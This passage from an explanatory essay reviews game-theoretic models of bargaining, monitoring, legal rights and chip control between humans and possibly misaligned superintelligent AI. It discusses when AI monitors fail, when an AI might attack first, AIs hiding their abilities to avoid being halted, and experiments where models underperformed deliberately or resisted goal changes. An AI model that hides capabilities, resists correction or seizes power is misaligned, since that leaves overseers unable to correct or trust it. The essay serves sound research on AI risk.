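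Suppose aligned variants leave humans a fifth of their resources (x = 0.2) and a detected cheat loses four-fifths of its own (σ = 0.8).

| Detection chance with aligned monitors (q) | Average loss from cheating (σq) | Misaligned share beyond which monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | about 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

When q is 0.5, the system can recover as long as fewer than half of the AIs are misaligned. At exactly half, the chance of detection falls to 0.25 and a cheat loses 0.2 on average, the same amount an aligned variant gives away. When q is 0.3, monitoring fails once about one AI in six is misaligned.

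These numbers are illustrative results from a model that may leave out some of the ways AI developers select variants. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including developers retiring a variant or customers leaving it, so companies and markets could do some of the policing. He recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. That would stop misalignment from spreading to the monitors in this way, but humans might not understand what a superintelligence was doing, and a separately built AI would also need someone to check it.

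### Courts and contracts

Under present law, AIs are property and cannot sue. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this pushes humans and capable, misaligned AIs towards conflict. In their basic game, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

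One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and bring claims for damages, as corporations already can. It does not include a treaty in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, because no court could enforce one. If either side broke the treaty, the other would no longer exist to sue.

Courts can enforce small bargains that the parties could not enforce themselves. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 from completing a sale and 1 if there is no sale. Without a court, whoever performs first may get nothing while the other gets 5, so neither performs. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, both do better by performing. Many such trades would give humans and AIs growing benefits that a war would end. An AI with property would also have something for a court to take away.

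For this to keep the peace, humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an AI that is better than humans at everything may gain from hiring them. They compare the AI to a lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour but would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. If the AI is short of computer chips, it might pay humans to maintain its machines and save its computing power for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need, it may prefer to let them starve. Mohseni adds that the value of human work must exceed the share of resources humans need, and that the AI must be unable to get the same work more cheaply from other humans.

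Existing courts are also poorly prepared. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who has catalogued where existing law falls short in governing AI agents, systems that act on their own. Salib and Goldstein argue that rules meant to hold humans accountable will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. They want the law to give AIs rights but also impose duties, such as bans on buying weapons or improving themselves without supervision. Without these duties, an AI that can own property could buy the means to overpower its trading partners.

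Courts depend on someone else, usually the state, to enforce their rulings. Salib and Goldstein concede that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could attack with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Their case for legal rights is strongest for AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would still lose a great deal in a war. Courts could help those AIs and humans trust each other, but they could not enforce a settlement against a superintelligence.

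### Who would make humans keep their promises?

A promise not to shut an AI down is hard to believe because humans would give up a lot by keeping it. In the 5,000-point game, suppose humans exploit an AI that does not resist, and give it 1,500 of their 5,000. The AI gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no split would satisfy both, because the AI would need at least 1,000 and humans would be left with at most 2,999.

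Even if a settlement would benefit both sides, humans could later repeal the AI's rights. Nixon's promise to South Vietnam failed because Congress could forbid him to keep it, and an AI company's promise could fail in the same way if a legislature outlawed what it had promised. The AI would also know that humans had a reason to disable it before it became stronger. If it expected them to eventually break the agreement, it might attack first.

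Salib and Goldstein think contract rights are more credible because humans would lose future trade by abolishing them. They observe that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote in many elections, and that few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. This is a useful precedent, but many of those foreigners have governments that can retaliate on their behalf, while an AI might have no one to do so until it could retaliate itself.

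A human court could still rule against a company that cheated an AI, and would be more likely to do so if the sums were small and the public benefited from the trade. The court would be much less reliable if the government believed that honouring a contract would let the AI take over. Legal rights would therefore protect an AI least in the dispute most likely to start a war.

### Control of chips and electricity

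Humans may not need an enforcer as intelligent as the AI if they control something it requires, such as the chips and power it runs on. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips if humans were losing a conflict. The system would not have to be fully reliable, because a good chance of losing those chips would make an attack less attractive. Humans could manage without the chips more easily than an AI could, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware.

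In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs humans and does not care about them will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if they can impose a large enough loss on it when bargaining fails. That loss, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, must be greater than the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI.

Suppose humans need a share of 0.10, and the AI could produce 100 units of whatever it values. If humans can destroy 30 units, γ is 0.30 and the threat is large enough. If the AI's potential output grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, and humans can still destroy only 30, γ falls to 0.03. The AI would then rather suffer the damage than leave humans a tenth of the resources. To keep the bargain possible, humans would have to be able to destroy more than 100 units.

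Human help can make up part of the difference. If it still provided 8 percent of the AI's productivity, adding that 0.08 to the threat's 0.03 would give humans leverage of 0.11, just above the 0.10 they need. This assumes that a tenth of the resources would also be enough to keep human workers and institutions going. Technology could also reduce what humans need. If they could live as well as before on 0.02 of the resources, the threat alone would be enough.

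A large enough threat makes an acceptable deal possible but does not ensure that humans get it. An AI that bargains well may offer them only a little more than they would have after a conflict. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions in which humans posed no threat and the AI did not care about them. A deal that left both sides better off than they would be without each other was possible in 62 percent of the cases, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

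Whoever controls the chips also decides whom that control protects. In another of Mohseni's examples, a group making up 5 percent of humanity controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI does not care about the group, its members stay better off than before AI until the AI is more than 90 percent independent. The rest of humanity needs a highly aligned AI at a much lower level of independence. That gap depends on his assumption that the rest bargain from a weaker position and have more to lose in a conflict. Still, a small group with a monopoly would have little reason to share its advantage.

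Control of chips comes closest to giving humans the strength that Walter's theory requires, at least for a while. But the AI would have a strong reason to build its own chip factories or disable the dead hand. The threat also does not make humans keep their own promises, and might lead them to demand more.

### Promises built in before the shift

If no enforcer could control a superintelligence later, humans might try to bind it earlier. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can halt development of a more powerful AI after the first period and keep their present terms, or let it continue and accept whatever bargain they get later.

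Suppose halting AI development leaves humans and the AI with 5 each. Continuing would create 100, but humans expect the stronger AI to give them only 3, so they halt. Both would be better off if development continued and humans got 10 and the AI 90. Humans would let it continue if the AI could commit to giving them 10, but that commitment would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whatever enforced it. The terms would also depend on who was stronger when the two sides agreed to them, so Mohseni recommends making the commitment while humans can still halt development.

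A promise could be built into the AI's own goals, as a form of alignment, so that the AI would not want to break it. Mohseni measures alignment on a scale from 0, where the AI cares only about its own goal, to 1, where it cares only about human welfare. In one worked example, he varied how independent the later AI was and how well it bargained. Humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of these cases when alignment was 0, in 86 percent when it was 0.8, and in none when it was at least 0.998. Moderate alignment made wasteful halts more common because it gave humans a better deal in the first period, and so more to lose by continuing. The exact values depend on how the two sides' gains are measured, but the example shows that a partly aligned AI might not solve the commitment problem.

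Humans would also have to check that the promise was there. If they halt every AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. In Mohseni's model, all capable AIs hide their abilities if doing so has a small enough downside and such AIs are not too common. He notes that researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they do not show that a future AI would succeed in deceiving its makers.

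Of the candidates, only a built-in promise would avoid the need for a stronger enforcer once the AI has become superintelligent. But humans would have to get the promise right before they could see how the AI behaved with overwhelming power. The promise would also bind only the AI, so the AI would still need some assurance against humans until it had that power.

### Could cooperation survive without an enforcer?

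Mohseni argues that binding institutions do not remove the need for alignment. If a law still protects humans after they have lost their leverage, either another AI enforces it or something inside the AI makes it comply. If another AI enforces it, humans depend on whether that AI cares about them. Like a second guarantor appointed to watch the first, the enforcer also needs a reason to keep its promise. If something inside the AI makes it comply, humans are still relying on alignment.

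Thompson is more hopeful. He cites research on societies in which people cooperated without a state to enforce their agreements, and argues that a selfish superintelligence might also restrain itself. In his third model, a single AI rules over humans who cannot leave. If it takes everything, they produce less in future, so a patient AI taxes them instead. With the numbers used earlier, the AI taxes rather than plunders if it values the next period's income at least half as much as this period's, which is the same condition as for skimming. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could make backups of itself and last indefinitely.

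In his last model, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, who respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so it may pay for them in advance. If the goods are worth 10 to it and ignoring humans is worth 4, it will pay as long as it values goods delivered later at 40 percent or more of their present worth. Neither side needs a third party to enforce the deal, because the AI pays first and humans then deliver to keep it from taking what little they have.

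The two accounts partly answer different questions. Thompson asks whether humans can avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they can stay as well off as they were before AI. Humans who pay heavy taxes to a machine may survive but be much poorer than before. Thompson accepts that humans' position worsens from one model to the next.

The accounts also differ over what happens when human work loses its value. Suppose a patient AI collects 6 per period by taxing humans. If it could make 8 by using their land and energy itself, it would earn more by replacing them, and valuing the future more highly would strengthen its reason to do so. Thompson's account does not give the AI this option. He argues that humans could keep a comparative advantage in simple work, but that protects them only while their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Mohseni notes that the United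 States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

An AI that had no use for humans might still leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they had. He thinks an AI with unlimited goals would want their resources, but admits that AI goals may be limited. In that case, the AI might give up little by sparing humans, so it would not have to care about them nearly as much to do so.

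Thompson therefore gives good reasons why an AI might keep a bargain that still benefits it, but he does not show that the bargain would continue to do so. When the bargain stopped benefiting the AI, Mohseni's conclusion would apply, and humans would depend on the goals of the AI or of whatever enforced the bargain against it. Human promises would be easier to enforce by then, since a superintelligence could punish humanity without anyone's help.
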